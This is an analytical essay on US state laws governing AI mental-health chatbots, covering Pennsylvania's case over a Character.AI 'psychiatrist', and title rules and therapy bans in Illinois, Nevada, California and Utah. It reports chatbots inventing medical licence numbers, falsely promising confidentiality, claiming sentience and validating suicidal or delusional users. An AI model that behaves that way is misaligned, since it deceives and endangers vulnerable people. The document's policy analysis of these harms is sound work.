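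The investigator asked whether Emilie could assess him to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," it replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have gone to medical school at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be registered in Britain as a specialist in psychiatry. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. By 17 April 2026 users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

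The Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or to "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a licence. The state argues that Character Technologies itself broke the act by letting a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor talk with the public. The act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that any individual was injured, so the board does not have to show that the advice was bad.

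The state wants an injunction rather than a fine. Governor Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was seeking an order to stop companion bots from posing as licensed professionals and from providing medical advice. The petition's evidence fits the ban on posing as licensed professionals well. Banning medical advice would bring back the difficulty of deciding when a remark about tiredness and low mood counts as such advice.

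Character Technologies does not comment on pending litigation, but its spokesperson said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* that users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment and role-play. The spokesperson added that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that the character is not a real person and that nobody should rely on it for professional advice. In the law firm Dechert's summary, the resulting legal argument is that users cannot reasonably claim to have relied on a conversation the company told them was fictional.

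That argument is stronger against an injured user's lawsuit than against the board, which does not have to show that anyone believed Emilie. Still, the setting must matter to some degree. An actor who plays a surgeon on television is not practising medicine, even if the script includes a licence number. A user of a role-play site may want the psychiatrist to stay in character, and the investigator had created a character of his own for the conversation.

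On the other side, an actor does not ask viewers about their symptoms and offer them an assessment. Emilie also falsely claimed to have a Pennsylvania licence in answer to a question about the real world. I think the state has the better argument on that narrow point. A user who is ill and a user who is playing a patient could type the same question, and the company cannot reliably tell them apart, so it should not let its model falsely tell either one that it is licensed.

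No ruling on the injunction appears to have become public by early December 2026, and the company may soon sell the product. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), posted on 12 October, the company announced that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, at just over $32 million. The bankruptcy court scheduled sale hearings for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

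A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so Pennsylvania can probably continue to seek its injunction. It is less clear whether an order against Character Technologies would bind the new owner, and the state may have to add that owner to the case.

### Who is making the claim

Other chatbots have made false claims like Emilie's. In June 2026 the newsroom Spotlight PA repeated the investigator's test on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all supplied false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The problem was common, but a test of ten chatbots cannot measure how common it is across the market.

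The reporter sometimes chose a ready-made character but, when necessary, typed in a description to create a doctor. This weakens part of the result. If a user tells a chatbot to play a Pennsylvania doctor and then asks for its licence number, the chatbot is arguably following instructions when it invents one. Someone who finds Emilie through a search has given no such instructions. The test shows that these products had no reliable block on false licence numbers, but it does not show that they routinely deceived people who wanted the truth.

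At least three parties contribute to a false claim on a role-play site. In Emilie's case, the character's creator wrote the description, the company supplied the model, and the investigator, as the user, asked the question. The model apparently made up the Pennsylvania licence in its answer. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and a company could invoke it for the written description. The protection looks much weaker for a licence number that the company's own model generated.

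California's law does not distinguish among these cases, because it applies to whoever "develops or deploys" the system. This makes enforcement easier, since the state doesn't have to track down an anonymous user who wrote a character for fun. Read literally, the law might also cover a novelist who asks a chatbot to play a psychiatrist in a scene. A sensible board would not pursue that case, but a company challenging the law on free-speech grounds would cite it.

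A better rule would be strictest about the company's advertisements and ready-made characters, almost as strict about characters that users publish for strangers, and would allow a user's own private fiction. Even in private fiction, the chatbot could drop the role when a user sincerely asks whether it is licensed. There would be some disputes over which questions are sincere, but far fewer than over what counts as therapy.

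A disclaimer above the chat box may tell users that everything is fictional while the character claims to be a doctor. Users who are new, frightened or very young may well believe the character, which answers their personal questions and follow-ups. New York's S7263A, a bill on chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, would not let operators escape liability by notifying users that they were talking to a non-human system. According to Dechert, operators could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill passed the state Senate on 26 May 2026 and went to the Assembly.

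I think the New York approach is right for false claims to a licence. A disclaimer helps most when it explains something a user could misunderstand, such as the limits of a symptom checker, and much less when the chatbot's next message contradicts it. The company controls the model and could prevent the contradiction, and it should be easier to stop a chatbot from inventing licence numbers than to add a warning strong enough to outweigh them.

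### How well a transcript works as proof

A title rule is practical to enforce because investigators can collect the evidence without the company's cooperation. They can open an account, ask whether the character is licensed, save the reply and check any license number it gives against the state's register. A company can run the same test before releasing its product, so it has no good excuse for missing a violation.

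Test conversations provide limited evidence because chatbots do not give the same answer every time, and a company can change or remove a character on the day it receives a complaint. A test also proves only that the chatbot made a false claim to an investigator. The state would need the company's logs to show how many members of the public received one. Removing Emilie alone would accomplish little, since users have created more than eighteen million characters on Character.AI, according to the petition.

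At Tennessee's maximum of $5,000 per violation, 6,400 violations would cost $32 million, roughly the winning bid for the entire Character.AI platform. Counting each false claim as a separate violation therefore threatens a company more than the $5,000 ceiling does on its own. Emilie's 45,500 interactions are about seven times as many, but they came from users everywhere, and Pennsylvania has not shown how many contained a false claim, so multiplying them by $5,000 would not give a likely fine.

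### The same lie as a deceptive practice

Regulators can pursue the same false claims under consumer protection law, whether or not a title is protected. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained about therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, a tool for building chatbots. After trying both services as creators of characters and as ordinary users, the coalition alleged that characters invented licence numbers, falsely promised confidentiality and gave replies that broke the companies' own terms of use. The Consumer Federation of America sent the complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C.

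Two months later the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation into whether the same two services had deceptively marketed themselves as mental health tools. Paxton alleged that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals and promised privacy, while the terms allowed the companies to record conversations and use them for advertising and development. His office issued civil investigative demands, which require a company to produce documents and answer questions before any lawsuit. The demands don't prove the allegations, but they give the state a way to see the companies' logs, which an investigator with a test account can't do.

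The Federal Trade Commission applied this approach to advertising in its case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and it did not have to decide whether the software was practising law. The final order, in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

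Applied to mental health, that order would let a company advertise that its chatbot performs like a therapist if the company could prove it, whereas under Tennessee's rule good evidence would apparently be no defence. The 2025 trial of Therabot would not be enough proof under the order, because it compared the chatbot only with a waiting list.

DoNotPay wrote its own slogans, whereas Character Technologies can point to its disclaimers and to the users who write its characters. These defences have not persuaded state attorneys general. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) describes an October 2026 filing in Character Technologies' bankruptcy case, in which 40 attorneys general raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices. The office says some characters on the platform present themselves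 as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

*Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that by late November the coalition had grown to 42 members, including Pennsylvania's attorney general, and argued that the service appears to violate state laws on unfair and deceptive practices. A court can approve or reject the sale without accepting this allegation.

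The auction shows why false promises of confidentiality can matter more than false titles. The Illinois Attorney General's Office objected that the chat histories behind more than 21 million US accounts were for sale, including conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company answered in its December announcement that the buyer will run the platform, that chat histories are moving so that users can keep their accounts, and that under-18 accounts are excluded. Even if the buyer does nothing wrong, a user who believed a character's promise of confidentiality was wrong about who could end up with the conversation. Unlike a rule limited to titles, a rule against deception would cover that promise.

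PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that attorneys general are applying long-standing consumer protection laws to AI products generally. Under these laws, they can act against a chatbot that uses no protected title, but they must show that the overall impression was misleading. Disclaimers and the fictional setting therefore matter more than they do under a strict title rule.

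### The titles nobody owns

A title rule protects only the titles on a state's list. "Psychologist" is on nearly every list, but "coach", "guide" and "companion" generally are not, so a company can quickly rename its chatbot to avoid the rule. California's ban on implying that a licensed human is giving the advice covers some evasions, such as a character that talks about the patients in its practice. It does not cover a "wellness companion" that describes itself as AI and then does everything a therapist does.

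The reach of California's approach depends on which titles are protected, and the United Kingdom is an especially clear example. "Clinical psychologist" and "counselling psychologist" are protected titles there, but "counsellor" reportedly is not, so a person without any training may use it. If Parliament applied California's approach to the existing protected titles, a chatbot could still introduce itself as a counsellor. Banning software from using a word that any untrained person may use would be hard to justify as title protection. A ban on falsely claiming to be a registered member of a professional body would be easier to justify, because that claim could mislead consumers whatever the status of the title.

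### What the rule does for someone in trouble

Banning chatbots from claiming licences they don't hold takes nothing of value from users, who can still ask about medication at midnight and still be comforted. It also removes a danger, because a chatbot that contradicts a patient's doctor would be more persuasive if it claimed to be a psychiatrist. The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III's death alleges that a chatbot made a similar claim.

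But most harm from chatbots validating their users probably doesn't depend on a false title. Eugene Torres first used ChatGPT for office work. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, which it could have done without claiming any profession. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI label did not weaken the influence of flattering advice. They did not test false claims to a licence, which may add to that influence, but their result is a reason to doubt that removing such claims would make flattery much safer.

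Chatbots often falsely claimed to be sentient in the logs of delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied. For someone losing touch with reality, believing this is probably more dangerous than believing that a chatbot holds a Pennsylvania medical licence. Neither California's law nor Tennessee's forbids a chatbot from claiming to be sentient.

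## Bans on unlicensed therapy by AI

Rules about titles don't cover a chatbot that never claims a licence, even though it can do much of what a therapist does. Several states have therefore tried to extend practice protection to software, so that only a licensed person may provide therapy, whatever the provider calls it. Nevada passed a narrow law of this kind in June 2025, and Illinois passed a much broader one in August. Rhode Island, Vermont, Maine and Colorado passed related laws in 2026. California's legislature approved a version almost unanimously that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

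These laws revive a problem that New York's practice act never solved. A state that reserves therapy for licensed practitioners has to define it, and the definition now has to work for chatbots that millions of people use to discuss all kinds of subjects.

### Illinois, clause by clause

The main clause of Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (HB 1806, Public Act 104-0054) bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The clause mentions internet-based AI only as one way of breaking the rule, so the ban also applies to unlicensed humans who offer therapy.

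The clause's scope depends on the definition of therapy, which covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The first two verbs are familiar in licensing law, but "improve" is far broader, because a service can improve the mental health of someone who has no disorder. Read literally, the definition covers a yoga teacher who promises to help people relax, and it certainly covers a chatbot that helps someone stop panicking.

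The new Act has no equivalent of the older counselling act's exemption for unregulated human-service occupations, so on paper a law about AI also narrowed what unlicensed humans may do. The legislature probably did not intend that, since the Act's purpose clause is about protecting people who seek therapy from unqualified providers. A sensible regulator will leave yoga teachers alone, but they depend on its judgment because the statute does not exempt them.

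The Act has three exemptions: for religious counselling, for peer support, and for public self-help materials and educational resources that do not purport to offer therapy. A chatbot is not clergy and lacks the personal experience of mental illness or addiction that peer support requires, so only the third exemption could apply to it.

Suppose a woman in Chicago asks ChatGPT every night for a month for help with panic attacks. It suggests breathing exercises and asks how the last attack went. The service is improving her mental health, so it falls within the definition, and no licensed professional is conducting it. OpenAI's best answer would be that ChatGPT is a public educational resource and that the company has never claimed to offer therapy. The state could reply that educational materials such as books don't ask about a reader's last panic attack. Either reading is plausible, because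 the exemption does not specify whether "materials" can be conversational.

Under OpenAI's reading, any company can avoid the main clause by not saying what its product does. For everyone except clinicians, the Act would work much like a rule on what they can claim about their products. Under the state's reading, the Act bans one of the most common uses of general-purpose assistants, and hundreds of thousands of Illinois residents probably use an unlawful service. A legislature seems unlikely to choose either result deliberately.

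The Act's limits on licensed clinicians are much more precise. A clinician may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping records. The client must consent in writing before AI records or transcribes a session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the clinician reviews and approves it. A clinician may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or engage in "therapeutic communication" with a client.

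The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, which is the closest the Act comes to describing validation. But the definition covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting, and the clause that uses it binds only licensed professionals. A counselling practice in Peoria therefore cannot give its clients a chatbot that comforts them between sessions, though those clients can still turn to a general-purpose assistant for comfort at any hour.

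The Illinois Act is strictest about the kind of chatbot with the best evidence and the closest oversight. It has no exemption for research or for chatbots under clinical supervision. In the 2025 trial of Therabot, clinicians reviewed the chatbot's messages, but a licensed clinician who ran the same trial in Illinois would apparently break the Act.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which also licenses the state's therapists, enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty for a popular app could be $10,000 if the department counts the app once, or far more if it counts each user.

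### Nevada's narrower wording

Under Nevada's AB 406, a company may not state or imply that its AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or knowingly program the system to state or imply it. The company also may not present the system as a therapist, a counsellor, a psychiatrist or anything else that people commonly call such a professional. Because this rule depends on common usage rather than on which titles are legally protected, a company cannot avoid it by choosing a professional-sounding name that no licensing board regulates.

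The rule on design bars a company from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health enforces the law, with a maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation. As in Illinois, self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care are exempt.

Nevada's design rule covers only AI "specifically programmed" to provide therapy, which excludes general-purpose assistants much more clearly than anything in the Illinois Act. OpenAI built ChatGPT to answer questions on any subject, and people using it for comfort does not change how the company programmed it. The rule therefore does not apply to the products most people confide in.

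Violations can also be hard to prove. A company might market its app as a friendly companion but instruct the chatbot, in the standing instructions known as a system prompt, to take users through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. That app would break the design rule, but an investigator with a test account would see only the replies. The state would need the prompt, the training data or the company's internal plans. The word "knowingly" causes a similar problem on role-play sites, where a company can plausibly deny having programmed a claim made by a character that a user created, at least until someone reports the character.

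### Why the counts of "ban" states differ

Published lists of states that ban AI therapy differ, mostly because their compilers count different things. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, for example, names Illinois, Pennsylvania, Florida and Nevada as states that have "begun to develop laws" on AI in therapy, which could include bills as well as statutes. Counting every law against false claims would add Tennessee and California, whose AB 489 restricts what a chatbot can claim to be. Some lists also include Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots but allows them.

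In Illinois, a chatbot that describes itself accurately can still break the law through what it does. In Nevada, this is true only if the company specifically programmed it to provide care, and under Tennessee's law and AB 489 it is not true. By this test, Illinois has a ban and Nevada has a partial one, while Tennessee's law and AB 489 regulate claims and are not bans, although headlines often group all four together. The 2026 laws in Rhode Island, Vermont, Maine and Colorado make a simple count of these laws even less informative unless its compiler states which kind each one is.

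### How California narrowed its ban

Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 903 in January 2026 under the same title as the Illinois Act. According to its digest, that version barred anyone from offering therapy, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducted it, and it provided for civil penalties. Legislators amended the bill four times over eight months before passing it.

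SB 903's definition of therapy narrowed as the bill was revised. In April, its definition of the relevant communication still covered "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" (Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, 2026). The final text omits those words and defines "psychotherapeutic communication" as an interaction "in a clinical or professional setting" that aims to diagnose or treat a disorder or concern involving mental health or substance use. Examples include offering therapeutic strategies designed to achieve mental health outcomes and working with a client on treatment goals. "Psychotherapy services" is defined more narrowly still, and is limited to diagnosing or treating a disorder. Neither definition includes the verb "improve", which the Illinois law uses.

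The bill also excludes "general wellness education, instruction, or guidance" from psychotherapeutic communication if it is intended to promote overall health rather than to treat a specific disorder or concern. Presumably this covers advice to sleep more and see friends but not a programme of graded exposure for a phobia. Most of what people ask chatbots falls between the two. For example, a man who writes that he has felt worthless since his divorce has a specific concern, and a reply about exercise and routine is both general advice and an attempt to help with that concern.

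An enforcer would need to prove several things about such a conversation, including its setting and purpose. A company that sells therapy sessions through an app has arguably created a professional setting, but it is hard to describe a general-purpose assistant on a phone in a bedroom that way. The user may want treatment while the company intends only to answer questions. The bill does not specify whose purpose counts, and companies would naturally argue that theirs does. The final wording would therefore probably not have covered ordinary use of ChatGPT, even by someone seriously ill.

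The bill let companies that provide or facilitate psychotherapy use AI only for administrative or supplementary support, with a few exceptions. AI could not make therapeutic decisions, produce diagnoses, detect emotions or assess how urgently someone needed care without a licensed professional's review and approval. It could hold therapeutic conversations with clients only if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law. The bill was looser than Illinois law, under which a clinician's approval does not make a therapeutic chatbot lawful.

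Under a separate clause, nobody could advertise or "purport to offer" psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, including by claiming that the chatbot is a therapist. California law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations.

The June version of the bill defined "use of artificial intelligence" as using AI to support a therapist, then restricted that use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that this would leave psychotherapy conducted entirely by AI unrestricted, and the July amendments deleted the definition. The committee also planned to remove a general exemption for tools cleared by the Food and Drug Administration, because it made the narrower exception for cleared chatbots redundant.

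The table compares the two statutes with the version of SB 903 that the legislature passed.

| | Illinois, HB 1806 | Nevada, AB 406 | California, SB 903 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioural health | Claims to provide professional care, and systems "specifically programmed" to provide it | Services to diagnose or treat a disorder, and claims to offer them through a companion chatbot |
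| Main exemptions | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care | Religious counselling, peer support, self-help materials, general wellness guidance |
| Chatbot that talks to a clinician's clients | Barred | Barred if specifically programmed to provide care | Allowed with a clinician's approval or federal clearance |
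| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per violation | No new fine; injunctions and existing remedies |
| Enforcer | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | The relevant licensing board |

### The arguments over SB 903

The sponsors were three associations representing psychologists, family therapists and behavioural health providers, along with a health workers' union. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the psychologists and family therapists argued that Californians already encounter products advertised as AI therapists, which lack training, clinical judgement and ethical accountability. If only licence holders can provide psychotherapy, a board can discipline somebody when it goes wrong. The letter's list of products includes Therabot, the name of the chatbot in the 2025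 trial, alongside others such as TherapistGPT, so the sponsors evidently did not think that evidence of benefit should decide the matter.

The best argument for the bans is accountability, because a company has no licence that can be revoked. The committee also cites a survey in which half of psychiatrists and more than 70% of counsellors worried that AI would worsen mental health overall. The survey is weaker support because it measures the opinions of professionals who compete with the chatbots.

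Joy Alafia, executive director of the family therapists' association and a supporter of SB 903, identified the harm that matters most in this debate. In a statement released by Senator Padilla's office, she warned about technology that can worsen psychotic episodes or "simply provide validation versus providing true therapeutic guidance". The experiments on sycophancy and the logs of delusional spirals show that she was right about the danger. But the people in those logs were mostly talking to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and SB 903 would probably not have applied to most of those conversations. Legislators had also deleted reassurance and empathy, the words closest to her complaint, from the bill's definition.

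The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected on different grounds. They argued that AI psychotherapy is already illegal in California because licensing law prohibits anyone without a licence from providing or advertising a licensed service. They said a second ban would duplicate the first and might confuse its interpretation. However, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes concern that mental health chatbots operate in a "legal gray area".

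The associations are right that the prohibition exists, but it helps against a chatbot only if a court agrees that software can practise psychotherapy and that the company is responsible when it does. Pennsylvania is still testing the equivalent question under its medical act. Even if the conduct was arguably already unlawful, a new statute could have usefully settled the question. One limited to clinical settings and disorders, though, would have settled it only for the easy cases.

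Canadian Lawyer's *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* quotes Robert Boykin of the technology trade group TechNet, who said that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in the way of intake and screening software that gets patients into care sooner. Hospitals made a similar complaint about scheduling and screening. The final text partly addressed the hospitals' complaint by allowing AI to book appointments, recommend that a distressed person see a professional, and administer and score a standard questionnaire. AI could not use the score to decide how urgently the person needed help.

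Under that compromise, a clinic with a long waiting list could collect scores automatically at midnight, but a human would have to read them before anyone moved up the list. Some patients would wait longer in a state where, as TechNet pointed out, every county is short of behavioural health workers. But a system that wrongly rates a suicidal person as low priority could do irreversible harm. Requiring a human to check the decision seems reasonable, provided the clinic has enough staff to do it promptly.

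### The veto

According to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), the Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on the last day for signing bills. Both votes were well above the two thirds needed to override a veto, but California's legislature rarely overrides a governor.

The record lists the veto but not the Governor's reasons. Opponents had argued that the bill was redundant and unclearly worded and would slow patient intake, but their arguments do not show why Newsom vetoed it. The veto also does not suggest that he is generally reluctant to regulate chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that he had signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots, on 10 September.

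Newsom also signed AB 1979, a broader bill on AI in health care, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), an online guide for practitioners. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences said the bill would bar health facilities, clinics and group practices from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that legally require a licence. If the signed version kept that provision, a California clinic cannot replace its therapists with a chatbot. The provision would not cover a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public.

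### Who would enforce a ban

The Board of Behavioral Sciences would have shared responsibility for SB 903, and its analysis describes how a licensing board would handle such a law. All the AI complaints it described were about therapists, which is not surprising because therapists' clients know whom to complain about and which board to write to, and AI is already common in their sessions. More than a quarter of the psychiatrists in an American Psychiatric Association survey use it to help with notes, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

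The Board estimated that SB 903 would increase complaints about its licensees by 5%, or 150 a year, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate the number of complaints about chatbots. A half-time analyst might be able to handle disputes over consent to note-taking software, but could not realistically investigate a national AI company. That would require obtaining the company's logs, hiring technical experts and responding to its lawyers.

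The Board had asked who would handle a chatbot that names no profession. In its final amendments, the legislature let the Director of the Department of Consumer Affairs choose the board. This solved the administrative problem, but every board the director could have chosen exists to supervise individual practitioners.

Under the bill's final text, a therapist whose employer required a non-compliant AI tool would not be disciplined for faults beyond the therapist's control, and the employer would be responsible instead. That is fair to the therapist, but the Board had said it was unclear who had jurisdiction over employers. The bill therefore moved responsibility from therapists, whom the boards could easily punish, to employers, whom they might not be able to punish. The main remedy would have been an injunction, as the final text no longer included the January version's civil penalties.

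The scope of the exemptions was unclear even to the Board, which would apply them. It asked legislators to consider apps that teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which clients often use between sessions. Its staff thought the July text did not address these apps unless they qualified as self-help materials that do not purport to offer psychotherapy. A small developer has little chance of working out whether such an app is lawful if the Board's own staff cannot. The Medical Board of California took a neutral position on the bill.

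Illinois has avoided some of these problems by making one department responsible for enforcement and setting a fine for violations. The reported effects there have come mostly from companies changing their own behaviour. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy app made by Slingshot AI, had blocked users in Illinois and was encouraging them to contact their legislators. Earkick, another mental health app, stopped calling its chatbot a counsellor and began calling it a chatbot for self-care.

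Ash's Illinois users lost a product built for mental health, and some probably moved to a general-purpose assistant that wasn't. Earkick's users kept the same kind of product under a new description. If relabelling is enough to comply, the ban has changed little beyond the marketing. If not, the state still has to prove that a chatbot for self-care is improving people's mental health unlawfully, which is an awkward case to bring.

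A ban also affects honest companies first, because a developer that advertises a therapy chatbot, publishes its safety tests and hires clinicians has supplied most of the evidence against itself. Regulators would get almost no such evidence from a developer that sells a companion chatbot for lonely people and never mentions mental health, even if its users are just as ill.

### Turning the ban into a test

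Developers who want to comply need a more concrete standard than the word "improve". InvisibleBench, a benchmark that Ali Madad published in 2025 for chatbots that support family caregivers, offers one. It tests models in conversations of varying length and scores them on safety, legal compliance, sensitivity to trauma, cultural fit and memory. A model fails outright for certain errors, including missing a crisis, giving harmful information, fostering unhealthy attachment and giving medical advice. Madad links the ban on medical advice to the Illinois Act.

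The benchmark is a practical way to apply a vague law. A developer can run it before release, find the conversations in which the model starts to diagnose, and correct that behaviour. A regulator could also run it without waiting for complaints. Because its conversations have many turns, the benchmark can catch problems that a single question would miss.

But a test of the model's words leaves out most of the facts that decide whether someone has broken the Act, such as who offered the service, how they advertised it and whether a clinician approved the reply. The same sentence about a depressive episode is lawful from a licensed counsellor, possibly exempt in a public self-help resource, and unlawful in a product sold as therapy. A model could therefore fail the test in a lawful product, or pass it in an app that breaks the Act by advertising an AI therapist.

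The benchmark is also narrower than the Act. Medical advice is fairly easy to recognise, but the Act's word "improve" would cover a warm conversation that leaves a caregiver less anxious. InvisibleBench rewards that kind of warmth, so a model could score highly for a quality that makes its service unlicensed therapy on the broadest reading of the Act.

Neither the Illinois Act nor a rule against medical advice fully covers the harm a chatbot can do by validating a user's beliefs. A chatbot that assures a user that his brother is plotting against him has not diagnosed anything or recommended treatment, so it does not break a rule against medical advice. It might still fail one of the benchmark's other conditions, such as those on harmful information or attachment. Madad chose those conditions because they matter for people's safety, but the Illinois Act has no equivalent for chatbots on the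 open market.

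## Rules that turn on a product's purpose: Utah and the FDA

Illinois and Nevada try to reserve therapy for licence holders. Utah had similar worries about chatbots, but its 2025 law, HB 452, lets companies offer them for mental health on conditions that depend on what the product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long sorted health products in a similar way. Software sold to treat an illness is a medical device, so a company usually needs the agency's permission before selling it, but usually doesn't need permission to sell nearly identical software for relaxation.

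Zach Boyd, director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, set out Utah's reasoning in a slide presentation, *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024). He considered licensing chatbots directly and prohibiting the more ambitious ones, but recommended neither. He thought licensing faced "numerous obstacles" and prohibition would stifle innovation, which might itself harm consumers. He also took the danger seriously, and one slide recounts a test in which a researcher told a chatbot that she wanted to climb a cliff and jump off, and it praised her for looking after her health.

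The office instead proposed a safe harbour that would protect companies from unlicensed practice laws and some negligence claims if they followed set safety practices. Companies would have to keep humans overseeing the chatbot until they had established its safety, and pay for a third-party audit. The legislature kept the safe harbour but dropped the requirement for human oversight, accepted internal audits, and removed the protection from negligence claims.

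### Which chatbots Utah covers

HB 452, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), defines a "mental health chatbot" by both its conversations and its apparent purpose. A product meets the definition only if it uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and if its supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can or will provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition.

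The reasonable-person test is the most useful part of the definition, because it means a company cannot escape the law just by choosing its words carefully. An app might sell weekly "sessions", open each one by asking about the user's mood and remember what upset them last time. Even if the company calls the app entertainment in its terms of service, many users would reasonably expect help with depression, and Utah could apply the law to it.

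The definition leaves out software that only plays scripted material, such as guided meditations, and software that only matches people with human therapists. It also covers only AI that works "with limited or no human oversight". Therabot might therefore fall outside the law, because clinicians reviewed every message during its 2025 trial. A company could avoid HB 452 by hiring clinicians to supervise its chatbot, which would arguably still serve the law's safety purpose.

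Companies may still struggle to tell whether the law covers them. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot*, a web page for companies, describes a covered product as one that people would believe is designed to "diagnose, treat, or otherwise improve" mental health. The word "improve", which caused trouble in Illinois, does not appear in the statute. The statute should prevail over the web page, but a small developer is likely to read the page first.

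General-purpose assistants are the hardest case, as they were in Illinois. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about panic attacks is having something close to a confidential conversation with a therapist. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, but a reasonable person might well believe it can help manage anxiety, as many users evidently do. On that reading, HB 452 covers ChatGPT. OpenAI would answer that the definition concerns the product as a whole, which people see as a tool for any task. That is probably the more natural reading, but the wording still allows the state to argue that ChatGPT is covered.

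### What Utah requires, and what it rewards

If a product meets the definition, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not human before a user first gets access, after more than seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or messages, and may share them only in limited cases, such as when a user's doctor requests the health information with the user's consent. It must label any advertisement in a conversation, and it may not use what a user tells the chatbot to choose or tailor advertisements for other products, such as by showing mattress offers to someone who mentions insomnia.

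The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces these duties with fines of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with maximums of $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. A court can also order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law. Misuse of private messages is harder to prove than a missing disclosure.

None of these duties limits what the chatbot can say to someone in trouble. A daily user would not see the disclosure again unless they asked, and Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as AI did not make people less susceptible to it. The privacy rules are more valuable because they address the danger that the sale of Character.AI exposed.

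Most of HB 452's safety provisions are voluntary. A company that follows them gains an affirmative defence, which means that if the state accuses it of unlicensed practice, it can defeat the accusation by proving that it met the conditions. The bill's summary calls this a "rebuttable presumption", which would have put more of the burden on the state, but the enacted text puts the burden on the company.

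To earn the defence, a company must write a safety policy, file it with the Division of Professional Licensing, and show that it was complying with the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data, its handling of users' information and its continuing safety work. The policy itself must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations, and describe how the company will do fifteen things. The most important are to:

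- involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot
- test it before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist
- identify foreseeable harms, and let users report bad conversations
- respond in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm
- put users' mental health and safety ahead of "engagement metrics or profit"

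The last item comes closer to the problem of sycophancy than anything in the Illinois or Nevada laws. A company that put safety first would sometimes have to train its model in ways that made it less popular. To check whether a company had done so, the state would probably have to examine how it trained the model and which measurements its managers followed.

The testing standard is demanding. Every model that Moore and colleagues tested in 2025 did worse than human therapists, so the general-purpose models of that period would have struggled to meet it. The standard may also make the wrong comparison, since it measures the chatbot against a therapist, whom many users do not have. A chatbot that was somewhat riskier than therapy but much better than no help would fail.

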